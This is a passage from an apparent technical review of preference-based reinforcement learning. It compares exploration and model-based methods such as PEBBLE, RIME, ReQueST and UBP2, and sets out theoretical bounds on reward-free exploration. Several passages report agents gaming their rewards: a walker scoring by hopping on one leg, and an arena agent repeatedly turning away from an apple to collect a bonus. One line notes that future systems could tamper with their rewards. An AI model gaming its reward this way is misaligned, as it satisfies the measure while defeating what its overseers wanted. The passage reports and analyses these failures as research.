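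RIME also filters the answers. If the reward model gives an answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, the program assumes it is a mistake and reverses it. It trusts answers that surprise the model less than a moving limit, which is generous at first and then tightens, and sets aside the rest. The table shows the average return in Walker, where a two-legged robot has to walk, and the success rate in pressing a button, over five runs each:

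| | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| With the early reward training only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| With the filters only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| With both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

Early reward training alone brought only small gains, and on Walker these could be due to chance. Combined with the filters, it added more than 200 points on Walker at both error rates, about two and a half standard errors. This makes sense, because a filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs a model that has already learned something.

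### Students, pilots and hand-written rewards

Lee and colleagues served as the human trainers for PEBBLE. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200, and never spent more than an hour. With another 200 answers, they got a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, whereas the benchmark's own reward had produced a robot that earned top scores by walking on one. These sessions show that people can teach behaviour for which no good reward function exists. However, the trainers knew the method well, and they didn't repeat the sessions without pretraining.

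Cheng and colleagues recruited five students with no background in robotics. Each gave 100 answers to teach the one-legged robot to do backflips, which took about 20 minutes including waiting time. The program mixed clips from RIME and PEBBLE in random order, so the students didn't know which method they were teaching. The robot trained with RIME learned clearly better and did several backflips in a row.

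Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. The researchers count these disagreements as errors, but some may come from flaws in the reward function. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that human judgments of drone acrobatics agreed with a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, so treating that reward as the truth would mean counting the other 39.3% of judgments as errors.

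RIME's results also give some reason to doubt that the students' errors resembled the Mistake teacher's. With 30% of answers reversed at random, RIME reached only 493 points on Walker from 500 answers, but it learned backflips from 100 of the students' answers, which had an apparent error rate of nearly 40%. This is only a hint, because the tasks differ. If the students mostly disagreed with the reward on close pairs, their answers would do much less harm than random reversals.

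Merk and colleagues used PEBBLE's pretraining method for a small quadrotor drone because nothing guides the policy until the reward model has some answers to learn from. They then trained an ensemble of reward networks that also estimates how uncertain each score is, and gave the drone a bonus for going where the networks disagreed. Their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a drone trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. The policies also worked without further training on a real 220-gram drone, which flew continuous loops and a vertical figure of eight.

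This shows that preference learning with an exploration phase can produce policies for a fast, fragile drone, as long as the exploration happens in a simulator, but it doesn't show that the phase was necessary. When the researchers added their changes to Preference PPO one at a time on the standard walking task, the return rose from 719 to 829 and then fell to 815. All of these changes concern reward learning rather than the exploration phase. The percentages for the drone are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the same kind of hand-written reward that often conflicted with people's judgments.

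### Behaviours that people can tell apart

A policy can visit many states without behaving in many different ways. A robot that flails constantly passes through many postures, but one clip of flailing looks much like another. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that entropy pretraining often produces such policies, and they pretrain a set of distinct skills instead.

In their method, the policy receives a skill code $z$ along with the state. A separate model learns which states each skill tends to visit, and the intrinsic reward is

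$$r_{\text{int}} = \ln q(s|z) - \ln p(s)$$

where $q(s|z)$ is the estimated density of state $s$ when the agent uses skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is its density over all skills. If crouching takes up 20% of the time under one skill and 5% of the time overall, a crouch under that skill earns $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A posture that is equally common under every skill earns nothing. The agent therefore covers different states with different skills, and keeps each skill recognisable.

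The skills also help in choosing which pairs of clips to ask people about. Some versions of PEBBLE choose pairs by disagreement between networks, as the 2017 system did. Mu and colleagues show that this tends to select clips of similar quality. Suppose two networks estimate the difference in reward between two clips, and one estimate is 1 too high while the other is 1 too low. If the true difference is 0, the networks predict a 73% and a 27% chance that a person will prefer the first clip. If the true difference is 3, they predict 98% and 88%, so they disagree much less. The program therefore keeps choosing close pairs, which people find hardest to judge. In Mu and colleagues' test with human labellers, people agreed with the true reward less often as the difference between two clips shrank.

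S-EPOA multiplies two terms to score a pair of clips:

$$\bigl(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\bigr)\,\bigl(1 + \text{disagreement}\bigr)$$

Here $R(z)$ is the estimated return of a skill, and the program rescales the difference and the disagreement to lie between 0 and 1. A pair from two skills with equal estimated returns and a disagreement of 0.8 scores 1.8. A pair with a difference of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.4 scores 2.1, so the program queries that pair first.

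The scripted teacher in these tests answers at random when the returns of the two full trajectories differ by less than a set share of the recent average return. With that share at 30%, the teacher could tell apart 46% of S-EPOA's pairs on the two-legged running task, compared with 24% of pairs chosen by disagreement. On the four-legged running task, it could tell apart only 29% and 25%, so most questions still got a random answer. Human labellers also agreed with the true reward more often on S-EPOA's pairs than on pairs from three other methods, but they gave only 20 answers per run, over three runs.

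Mu and colleagues also tested the four-legged running task without pretraining, and performance fell clearly whichever way the program chose its questions. Like the earlier test of PEBBLE, this is a single task with results shown as curves, but it supports using pretraining when the teacher is less reliable. It doesn't show that skill-based pretraining is better than entropy-based pretraining, because the comparison was with no pretraining. S-EPOA as a whole beat PEBBLE in most tasks, but it also chose questions differently and created extra training examples from the answers. Removing those examples also lowered its performance.

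### Does even coverage waste effort?

An entropy objective gives every state equal weight, but a person usually cares about very few of them. In the six-jointed arm with a million states, an agent can visit at most 1% of the states in ten thousand steps. If the person cares about 100 states, the agent would find one of them on average, even if it never visited a state twice. A walking robot also has many more ways to lie on the floor than to stand up, so a policy trained to visit varied states may spend much of its time on the floor.

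One reply is that, before the first question, the agent only needs to find states that differ in ways the person can rank, even if they aren't the right states. In the corridor, a preference for cell 2 over cell 0 was enough to start the agent moving the right way. The reward model is also a neural network, which can apply an answer about one posture to similar postures, so widely spaced examples are more informative than the 1% share suggests. Exploration also wastes little effort, since Cheng and colleagues explored for 9,000 steps in most tasks and for only 2,000 with a running robot.

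This reply works as long as the preference is graded. If the person cares only whether a screw ends up in the wall, two clips of an arm waving are equally worthless, however different they are. *B-Pref* doesn't cover this case, because all its tasks have rewards that change gradually with the robot's behaviour. It leaves sparse rewards to later work.

Another reply is to explore evenly only until the answers begin to arrive. Liang and colleagues do this in RUNE. It starts with 9,000 steps of entropy pretraining, and afterwards adds a bonus for states and actions on which the reward networks disagree:

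$$r_{\text{total}} = \text{mean score} + \beta_t \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If three networks score an action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the bonus is about 0.012. A bonus this small mostly affects the choice between actions with similar scores. But it steers the agent toward behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the person's answers so far, and it doesn't reward the agent for reaching states that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward.

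On robot-arm tasks, RUNE learned faster than versions of PEBBLE with either a continuing bonus for unusual states or one of two bonuses based on predicting the next state. Those versions still improved on plain PEBBLE. Exploration that ignored preferences was therefore useful even after the first answers, though less useful than exploration that took them into account.

The final success rates are less convincing. With 10,000 answers, PEBBLE swept the ball into the hole 80% of the time, and RUNE did so every time. But these are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation for PEBBLE is 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The numbers are the same for closing a door with 500 answers, so one failed run may explain the whole difference in both tests.

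RUNE also relies on correct answers. Cheng and colleagues tested it with teachers that reversed some answers at random, and averaged the results over five error rates and ten runs:

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 584 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 424 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 153 | 416 |
| Button press (success) | 50% | 27% | 86% |
| Sweep into (success) | 19% | 15% | 52% |
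| Hammer (success) | 26% | 12% | 42% |

RUNE did worse than PEBBLE on every task when the teacher's answers included mistakes. This is probably because contradictory answers also make the reward networks disagree, so the bonus can lead the agent back to behaviour that the teacher has already judged, but inconsistently. Mistakes can't distort entropy pretraining, because a state's distance from its neighbours doesn't depend on the teacher's answers. Covering states evenly is therefore safer while there are few answers and no way to check them.

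Neither kind of bonus lets the agent go straight to a state that matters. Suppose the person's answers suggest that they want the arm near the screw, and the agent has been there once. The reward model can give that old transition a high score, but the agent has no transition model to plan a route back with. It has to find the way again by trial and error, as its policy improves a little with each update.

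## Learning how the environment works before learning what people want, 2019 to 2026

An agent with a transition model could plan its way back to the screw after a single visit. Agents in the grid and robot experiments of 2013 and 2014 planned with such models, mostly with 25 states or fewer. From 2019, several groups tried this with neural networks, on tasks where the agent sees camera images or moves a simulated arm.

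### Questions about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, kept the two kinds of learning apart. Their method, ReQueST, has six steps:

1. *Explore.* The agent follows random policies with no person involved, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. *Fit a model.* The program learns which states an episode can start in and what each action leads to. Together, these estimates give any imagined trajectory $\tau$ a probability $p(\tau)$. If the states are images, the program first learns to compress each one into a short list of numbers.
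3. *Invent a query.* The program searches for an imagined trajectory that is both informative and realistic.
4. *Ask.* The user labels each transition in it as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. *Fit the reward model.* Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The program then returns to step 3, until the user is satisfied.
6. *Plan.* The agent uses the transition model to look for actions that lead to high predicted rewards.

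This method learns from labels rather than comparisons, so it is related to preference learning but isn't strictly an example of it. Reddy and colleagues note that users could compare the imagined trajectories instead.

In step 3, the program maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the labels would be and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose one trajectory has a usefulness of 5 and a log-probability of −20, and another has 3 and −4. If $\lambda$ is 0, the program shows the first. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, their scores are 1.0 and 2.2, so it shows the second.

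The program makes one query for each of four versions of $J$:

- *Disagreement* between the four networks, which finds behaviour they can't yet classify.
- *High predicted reward*, which exposes mistakes the agent would otherwise exploit. If the user labels such a trajectory neutral, the program has caught the error before the agent acts on it.
- *Low predicted reward*, which adds examples of danger that ordinary data rarely contain.
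- *Novelty*, the distance from everything the user has already labelled.

Each label has a fixed reward, which in a navigation task was 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. If the networks estimate that a move is 80% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe, its reward is $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$, so the agent would stand still instead.

### A trap the agent never visited

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in testing. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods in which a simulated user answered questions only about trajectories the agent had actually performed. Those questions almost never involved the trap, and the resulting agents fell into it in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent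 avoided the trap.

However, the researchers wrote the rule for movement in this experiment by hand instead of using a learned transition model, and each query showed a jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. The result therefore shows that asking about places the agent hasn't been helps, but not that exploration can produce a good enough model. When the test began from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse.

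A top-down car-racing game was a better test, because there the program did learn the model, from images of random driving. ReQueST again beat both other methods, even though training and testing started the same way. Those methods rarely showed the car leaving the road, so their reward models couldn't distinguish safe driving from unsafe. Removing the low-reward queries hurt ReQueST more than removing any other kind.

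The first generated drives were incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real image and keep it closer to what the model predicted. These results are averages of only three runs, with users who never found a video confusing.

### Apples, cliffs and contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a more complex environment. The agent moved around a simulated arena, which it saw through a camera, and had to eat three apples. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

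People also did the exploring. Twenty contractors steered the agent around the arena with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and stay away from the edge. They recorded 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million images, in 160 hours of work. The program trained a model on these trajectories to predict future images from past images and a series of movements.

Next, a contractor watched videos that the model had generated and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 videos came from random actions. The program designed the other 200 to have especially high or low predicted rewards. Drawing the curves took 10 hours, but those after about the first 250 did not noticeably improve the agent's performance.

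In ReQueST, 94% of the human time went into teaching the program how the arena worked, whereas in PEBBLE exploration replaces human work with simulated steps. This human work made training safer. Even in its best case, a standard agent that learned by trial and error from the true reward fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents during training, all of them mistakes by contractors. Its agent then ate two apples per episode, compared with three for the standard agent and one for an agent that moved at random.

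In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward, so the agent learned to push the blocks apart and ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent could still do the task because its rewards came from the contractors' curves.

The form of the feedback mattered a great deal. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, so the labels contained almost no examples of success. The curves also rewarded the agent for getting closer to an apple. The same difficulty arose in the corridor when the person cared only about the last cell.

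### Plans as a source of comparisons

ReQueST's agent starts planning only after the user has finished giving feedback. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoP-RL, in which the agent plans between questions and uses rejected plans as queries.

The agent first explores, and the program fits a transition model. Random actions were enough in a simple maze, but in harder tasks the agent received a bonus for novelty. To compute the bonus, the program trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the program uses the error as the bonus.

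To choose an action, the agent tries many random action sequences in the model and scores them with the current reward model. It keeps the best few, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. It carries out only the first action of the final plan, then plans again. Early rounds of the search produce poor, varied plans and the last round produces good ones, so the search supplies contrasting pairs without extra driving.

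From these pairs, the program picks those whose answers should reveal most about the reward. It scores each pair by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. If one network gives the first plan a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, the score is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both give it 50%, the score is zero. The program therefore asks about pairs for which the networks' predictions are confident but conflicting, and skips pairs for which every prediction is close to 50%.

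Liu and colleagues compared this with PEBBLE, using a scripted teacher that made no mistakes and skipped close pairs. Both methods got the same number of answers:

| Task | Method | Exploration runs | Later runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze, 60 queries | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze seen as images, 1,000 queries | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
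| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch, 80 queries | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 reward |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 reward |

The paper emphasises the runs after exploration, where the savings are large. Including exploration, MoP-RL needed 1,030 runs in the simple maze, compared with 350 for PEBBLE, and 2,508 in the itch task, compared with 250. MoP-RL used fewer runs overall only in the maze with images, where it succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts. Adding ten imperfect human demonstrations raised that to 11 of 16.

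The itch result is also hard to interpret, because PEBBLE might have done better with 2,500 exploration runs of its own. But more exploration didn't help PEBBLE in the maze with images, where it failed after both 2,000 and 5,000 runs.

Liu and colleagues justify the early exploration runs by pointing out that one model can serve many users. In the simple maze, MoP-RL would use fewer total runs than PEBBLE for six or more users, assuming that each user needed as many runs after exploration as the first and that PEBBLE explored only once.

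### A reward model that also predicts the next state

A program can also benefit from learning the dynamics without planning. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, also trained the reward model to predict the dynamics. Part of its network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, called a code. From this code, one simple layer predicts the code of the next state and another computes the reward.

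Suppose a robot can push a locked door with its left or right hand. The sensor readings differ, but the door stays shut either way. A network that has learned to predict outcomes can represent the two pushes similarly, so a person's feedback about one also affects the score of the other. An ordinary reward model may have to learn about each push separately.

The method, called REED, trains on every transition the agent has stored, including those from PEBBLE's exploration phase, so it needs no special data. It updates the codes before each round of questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), says this order gives the program more information about the environment when it chooses which pairs to show.

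The table shows average performance during training as a share of what an agent achieved with the true reward, over ten runs. REED has two versions, which differ in how the program checks its predictions:

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 answers | REED, 50 answers | PEBBLE, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 21% | 66% or 62% | 74% |
| Quadruped | 38% | 65% or 31% | 56% |
| Cheetah | 35% | 63% or 70% | 86% |

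Metcalf and colleagues say that REED does as well with 50 answers as existing methods do with 500. In these results, one version of REED does so on the four-legged robot, but REED falls somewhat short on the other two robots. The paper's abstract also reports 83% for the four-legged robot with 50 answers, but the detailed results give that figure for Meta-Reward-Net, a rival method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy performs. Even so, REED triples PEBBLE's score on Walker with the same 50 answers, which is a big improvement.

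On robot-arm tasks the gains were smaller. With 2,500 answers, the better version raised the score for pressing a button from 37% to 49%, and with 10,000 it made no difference. The other version failed completely. It trains the network only to match the next state's code, which the network can do perfectly by giving every state the same code. The better version avoids this by making the network pick the true next state from a set of alternatives.

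Metcalf and colleagues attribute the small gains to the stored transitions varying too little, since an arm's successive readings are much alike. This suggests that REED would benefit from an exploration phase that produces varied data. But every PEBBLE run in their tests began with the same 9,000 exploration steps, so we can't tell from the results how much the phase contributed.

### UBP2 learns both at once

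*UBP2*, from June 2026, drops the separate phase. The agent learns models of the dynamics, the reward and the long-run value of its actions together, as it acts and receives answers. At each step, it looks for the action sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\mu_q$ is the predicted value of everything after the plan's last step. The terms $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$ measure how uncertain the models of reward, dynamics and value are, mainly by how much several copies of each model disagree. The program adjusts the weights $\lambda$ as it learns. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and the horizon $H$ was 7 or 11 steps.

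This applies the optimism of UCB1 and UCRL2 to the environment and the person's wishes together. For example, a familiar plan might have a total predicted reward of 5 and uncertainties of 0.2 for both reward and dynamics, while an unfamiliar plan has a predicted reward of 4 and uncertainties of 1.0 for reward and 1.8 for dynamics. If both uncertainties have a weight of 0.5, and we leave out the discount and the final term, the plans score 5.2 and 5.4, so the agent tries the unfamiliar one.

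The researchers tested this on ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher and 500 to 10,000 answers per task. UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over all of training, compared with 63% for the same system without optimism. Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE, which don't use a transition model, averaged 62% and 61%. The gap was largest for opening a drawer, where UBP2 averaged 78% and RUNE 36%. However, on a running task with camera images, methods without a transition model did better than UBP2.

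Removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards barely changed the average, from 76% to 75.5%, while removing only the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered it to 70%. These tests used only five runs per task, and results on individual tasks varied a lot, but they suggest that the agent still benefits from exploring the environment for its own sake after the preference questions begin.

UBP2 shows that a preference learner with a transition model can do well on these tasks without a separate exploration phase, though such a phase might still help. The version without optimism resembles MoP-RL, but it also starts without a pretrained model, so none of the experiments compares a pretrained model with an untrained one. The number of answers also matters, because an agent that receives thousands over a million steps can waste the first few dozen without much harm, whereas MoP-RL had only 60 or 80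 in two of its tasks.

The designs also differ less than they seem to. UBP2 collects a batch of answers every 2,500 steps. If the first batch arrives after 2,500 steps, the agent acts until then on an untrained reward model and its bonuses for uncertainty, which amounts to a short exploration phase.

### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. Suppose 128 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then average about 2.6. With 3,000 plans it will average about 3.5, so searching more plans increases the overestimate. The model's largest errors tend to be in states that the exploration phase never reached.

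Rahtz and colleagues, whose planner compared 128 sequences at a time, traced many of their agent's failures to the transition model. Apples flickered in and out of the predicted images, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The flickering was particularly harmful because the program added a large bonus whenever an apple seemed to disappear at close range, which it treated as a sign that the agent had eaten it. An apple that vanished only in the model could earn the same bonus. The agent also found a way to exploit the bonus without any error in the model, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the apple left its view, and then turning back to do it again.

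These diagnoses concern individual failures. None of the experiments measured how often a planner chose a plan because of an error in the model, so the size of the problem in preference learning is still unclear.

One remedy is to stay close to the data, as ReQueST does when $\lambda$ is high. Its queries are then more realistic but can't cover rare situations. Another is to replan often, so that the agent detects when reality departs from the prediction. This takes computing time. Rahtz and colleagues replanned only every 50 steps, and a 15-second episode still took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. More data also helps, though their predictions stopped improving much at around 100,000 trajectories and still had the same flaws.

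A program can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as MOPO did in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. Reversing the signs of the bonuses in the example above gives the familiar plan a score of 4.8 and the strange one 2.6. The UBP2 paper tested this reversal on trained agents. The success rate fell from 86% to 51% for pressing a coffee machine's button and from 78% to 31% for opening a drawer, but hardly dropped for opening a tap. The paper suggests that its measure of uncertainty may be useful for exploring but a poor indicator of risk. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because UBP2 normally relies on its learned policy at this stage and the cautious version used the planner.

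Optimism corrects some errors in the agent's model, as in R-max, because the agent tries whatever the model overrates. This takes a few extra steps in a simulator, but a real robot may drive off an edge before it corrects the error.

### Who has the accidents

ReQueST lets the user label hypothetical crashes, so asking for labels is safe, though the exploration before it may not be. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration can lead the agent into unsafe states, and argue that the resulting model can be reused for many tasks, so each task accounts for only a small share of the damage. That is reasonable for scratches and dents, but it doesn't help if the first accident destroys the robot or injures someone.

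MoP-RL has the same weakness. Asking its questions requires no physical movement, but training its model takes 1,000 to 5,000 runs of random or novelty-seeking behaviour. The novelty bonus makes this worse on a real machine because it rewards any unfamiliar event, including a first fall down the stairs.

When people explore instead of the agent, the risk shifts to someone who can see the edge. Rahtz and colleagues also removed every trajectory with an accident from the data, retrained the model and collected new feedback. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. The program therefore didn't need recordings of accidents, because contractors could mark the agent down for merely coming close to the edge.

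This approach only works if there are warning signs before something dangerous happens. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is no intermediate stage between holding the cup safely and breaking it. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model also works for porcelain ones. For some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, too few people can explore safely. People also can't mark behaviour as unsafe unless they recognise that it is unsafe, which may become a problem if future systems find subtle ways to tamper with their own rewards.

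The safety record of the arena experiment also leaves out some of the development work. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing how well they did, which they point out nobody could do in the real world. They did this because the learned model's predictions didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. In principle, researchers could test the finished agent inside the learned model before releasing it.

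## What theory guarantees when exploration comes first, 2020 to 2026

Researchers learn little from testing an agent inside a learned model unless they know how wrong the model can be. In the experiments with neural networks, they didn't know this and couldn't calculate in advance how long an agent should explore. Since 2020, theorists have proved bounds on both the model's error and the amount of exploration needed for simpler environments, mostly ones with finitely many states.

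### Exploring once for every possible reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem precisely. The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each run, or episode, lasts $H$ steps. The agent first explores for $K$ episodes, observing states but no rewards. It then stops acting and receives a reward function that gives each step a reward between 0 and 1. From its stored data, it must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. With high probability, it must succeed for any number of reward functions, even ones chosen to expose gaps in the data.

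Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick a state and a step number. Give the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and train it with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Keep all the policies it produces, but make them choose at random once they reach the target.
2. Repeat this for every combination of state and step.
3. Draw policies at random from the whole collection, run them, and store the transitions.
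4. Count the transitions to estimate the probability of each next state.
5. When the reward function arrives, plan with these estimates.

The eleven-cell corridor has 110 combinations of cell and step. The agent cannot reach some of them, such as cell 9 at step 3. In an environment with chance events, it could reach others, but too rarely to collect enough data there.

The agent can neglect such states. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$, and they set $\delta$ to $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. At most $SH$ combinations of state and step are insignificant. The agent reaches each with probability below $\delta$ and can lose at most $H$ in reward after getting there, so the total loss is at most $SH \times \delta \times H = \epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the agent in the corridor could ignore any cell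 that every policy reaches in fewer than one run in 11,000.

This reasoning depends on rewards staying between 0 and 1. If a rare accident is a thousand times worse than anything else that can happen in a step, we must divide all rewards by a thousand to fit that range, and $\epsilon$ shrinks by the same factor. The agent must then study states that are a thousand times less likely to be reached, and the main term in the number of episodes grows a millionfold.

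### From errors in the model to errors in the plan

To see how the model's errors affect a plan, we can measure them by total variation, the largest difference between the model's and the real environment's probabilities for any set of next states. Total variation is half the sum of absolute differences that UCRL2 uses.

Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, and the total-variation error is at most 0.005 for every action in every state. Take any policy and replace the real transitions with the model's, one step at a time. Replacing the first transition shifts at most 0.005 of the probability from some next states to others. Nine rewards of at most 1 are still to come, so the policy's value changes by at most $0.005 \times 9 = 0.045$. The second replacement changes it by at most 0.040, and so on down to the tenth, which changes nothing because no rewards remain. The total is

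$$|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi| \le 0.005 \times (9+8+\dots+1+0) = 0.005 \times 45 = 0.225$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's true expected total reward and $\hat V^\pi$ is the model's prediction. In general, an error of $\eta$ per transition gives a bound of $\eta H(H-1)/2$.

The argument depends only on the reward function's range, so the bound of 0.225 holds at once for every policy and every reward function between 0 and 1. Whether a planner searches 3,000 plans or a billion for the highest prediction, it can't find one whose value the model overestimates by more than 0.225. The policy it chooses is at most 0.45 worse than the best one, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by 0.225 and underestimate the best policy's value by the same amount.

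The bound grows with the square of the episode's length. With 100 steps, the same error per transition allows a mistake of 24.75 out of a possible 100. Beyond 400 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible total, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Jin and colleagues point out that no agent can achieve the same small error in every state, because it may rarely reach some of them. They weight each error by how often a policy meets it. If the model is completely wrong about a state that no policy reaches more than once in 10,000 episodes, the estimate of a policy's total reward over a ten-step episode is off by at most 0.0009 as a result. Their algorithm keeps the sum of all such errors below $\epsilon$ for every policy and reward function.

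### How many episodes it takes

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success in every environment with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. If an agent knows its reward function from the start, about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ are enough, so preparing for every possible reward costs $S$ times as much.

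The extra factor comes from having to learn the probability of each state an action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If we choose 50 of those states in advance, the agent's estimate of the chance of landing in one of them will be off by about 0.004 on average. But if someone looks at the data first and puts the rewards on the states that came up too often, the error is about 0.04. Reducing that to 0.004 takes 100 times as many tries.

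Older exploration methods have weaker guarantees. For the maximum-entropy algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, Jin and colleagues could derive only a bound that grows with $S^5$ rather than $S^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) reports a bound on the order of $H^{11}S^2A/\epsilon^3$ for R-max.

Later work reduced the dependence on $H$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces the separate search for each state with a variant of UCRL2 that reduces the error in the predicted value of every policy under every reward. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Pierre Ménard and colleagues changed the agent's bonus for trying an action from the usual $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action. An action tried 10 times then earns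 ten times the bonus of one tried 100 times, instead of about three times, so the agent concentrates more on rarely tried actions.

The table shows the main terms for environments whose transitions can change from step to step, with the corridor at $\epsilon = 0.2$ as an example:

| Result | Main term | Episodes in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2020 | $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 605 million |
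| *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, 2020 | $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 60.5 million |
| Ménard and colleagues, 2021 | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 6.05 million |
| Lower bound, Ridel and Cohen, 2026 | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 6.05 million |

The last two rows match, so the guarantee is optimal up to constants and logarithms. In Ridel and Cohen's proof, the agent can wait at the start for any number of steps, and its actions have different effects at each step. What it learns about step 3 doesn't help with step 4, so it has to learn about $H$ environments instead of one. A robot arm's mechanics usually stay the same from one second to the next, and for such environments the lower bound is still $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$.

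These are worst-case figures. An agent that knows nothing in the corridor happens by chance needs only 45 steps.

The agent also needs far less data if it doesn't have to prepare for every reward. The factor of $S$ disappears when the reward is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, which Jin and colleagues had left as an open question. In reward-agnostic exploration, where the reward comes from a limited set, the main term falls to $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. Gen Li and colleagues reached this rate in 2024, but their bound has a second term that, in the corridor, dominates until $\epsilon$ is below about one ten-millionth. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises that threshold to 1/110 by reusing data from one continuous run instead of starting again many times.

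With $N$ possible rewards, the amount of exploration needed grows only with $\log N$, so preparing for 1,000 rewards takes about three times as much exploration as preparing for 10. This could help preference learners. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of 10 features, and 100 values per weight are precise enough, there are $100^{10}$ possible rewards, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 46.

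### REGIME asks for all its answers at the end

In these results someone hands the agent a reward function, whereas a preference learner has to estimate one. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many answers are enough if the agent explores first. Their method, REGIME, works like this:

1. *Explore.* The agent uses a reward-free method to learn a transition model.
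2. *Choose pairs.* The program uses the model to predict the average features of each policy, and picks $N$ pairs of policies whose differences earlier pairs haven't covered.
3. *Act.* The agent runs both policies in every pair.
4. *Ask.* People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
5. *Fit.* The program finds the reward weights that make the answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
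6. *Plan.* It computes the best policy for those weights in the model.

In step 2, the program maximises

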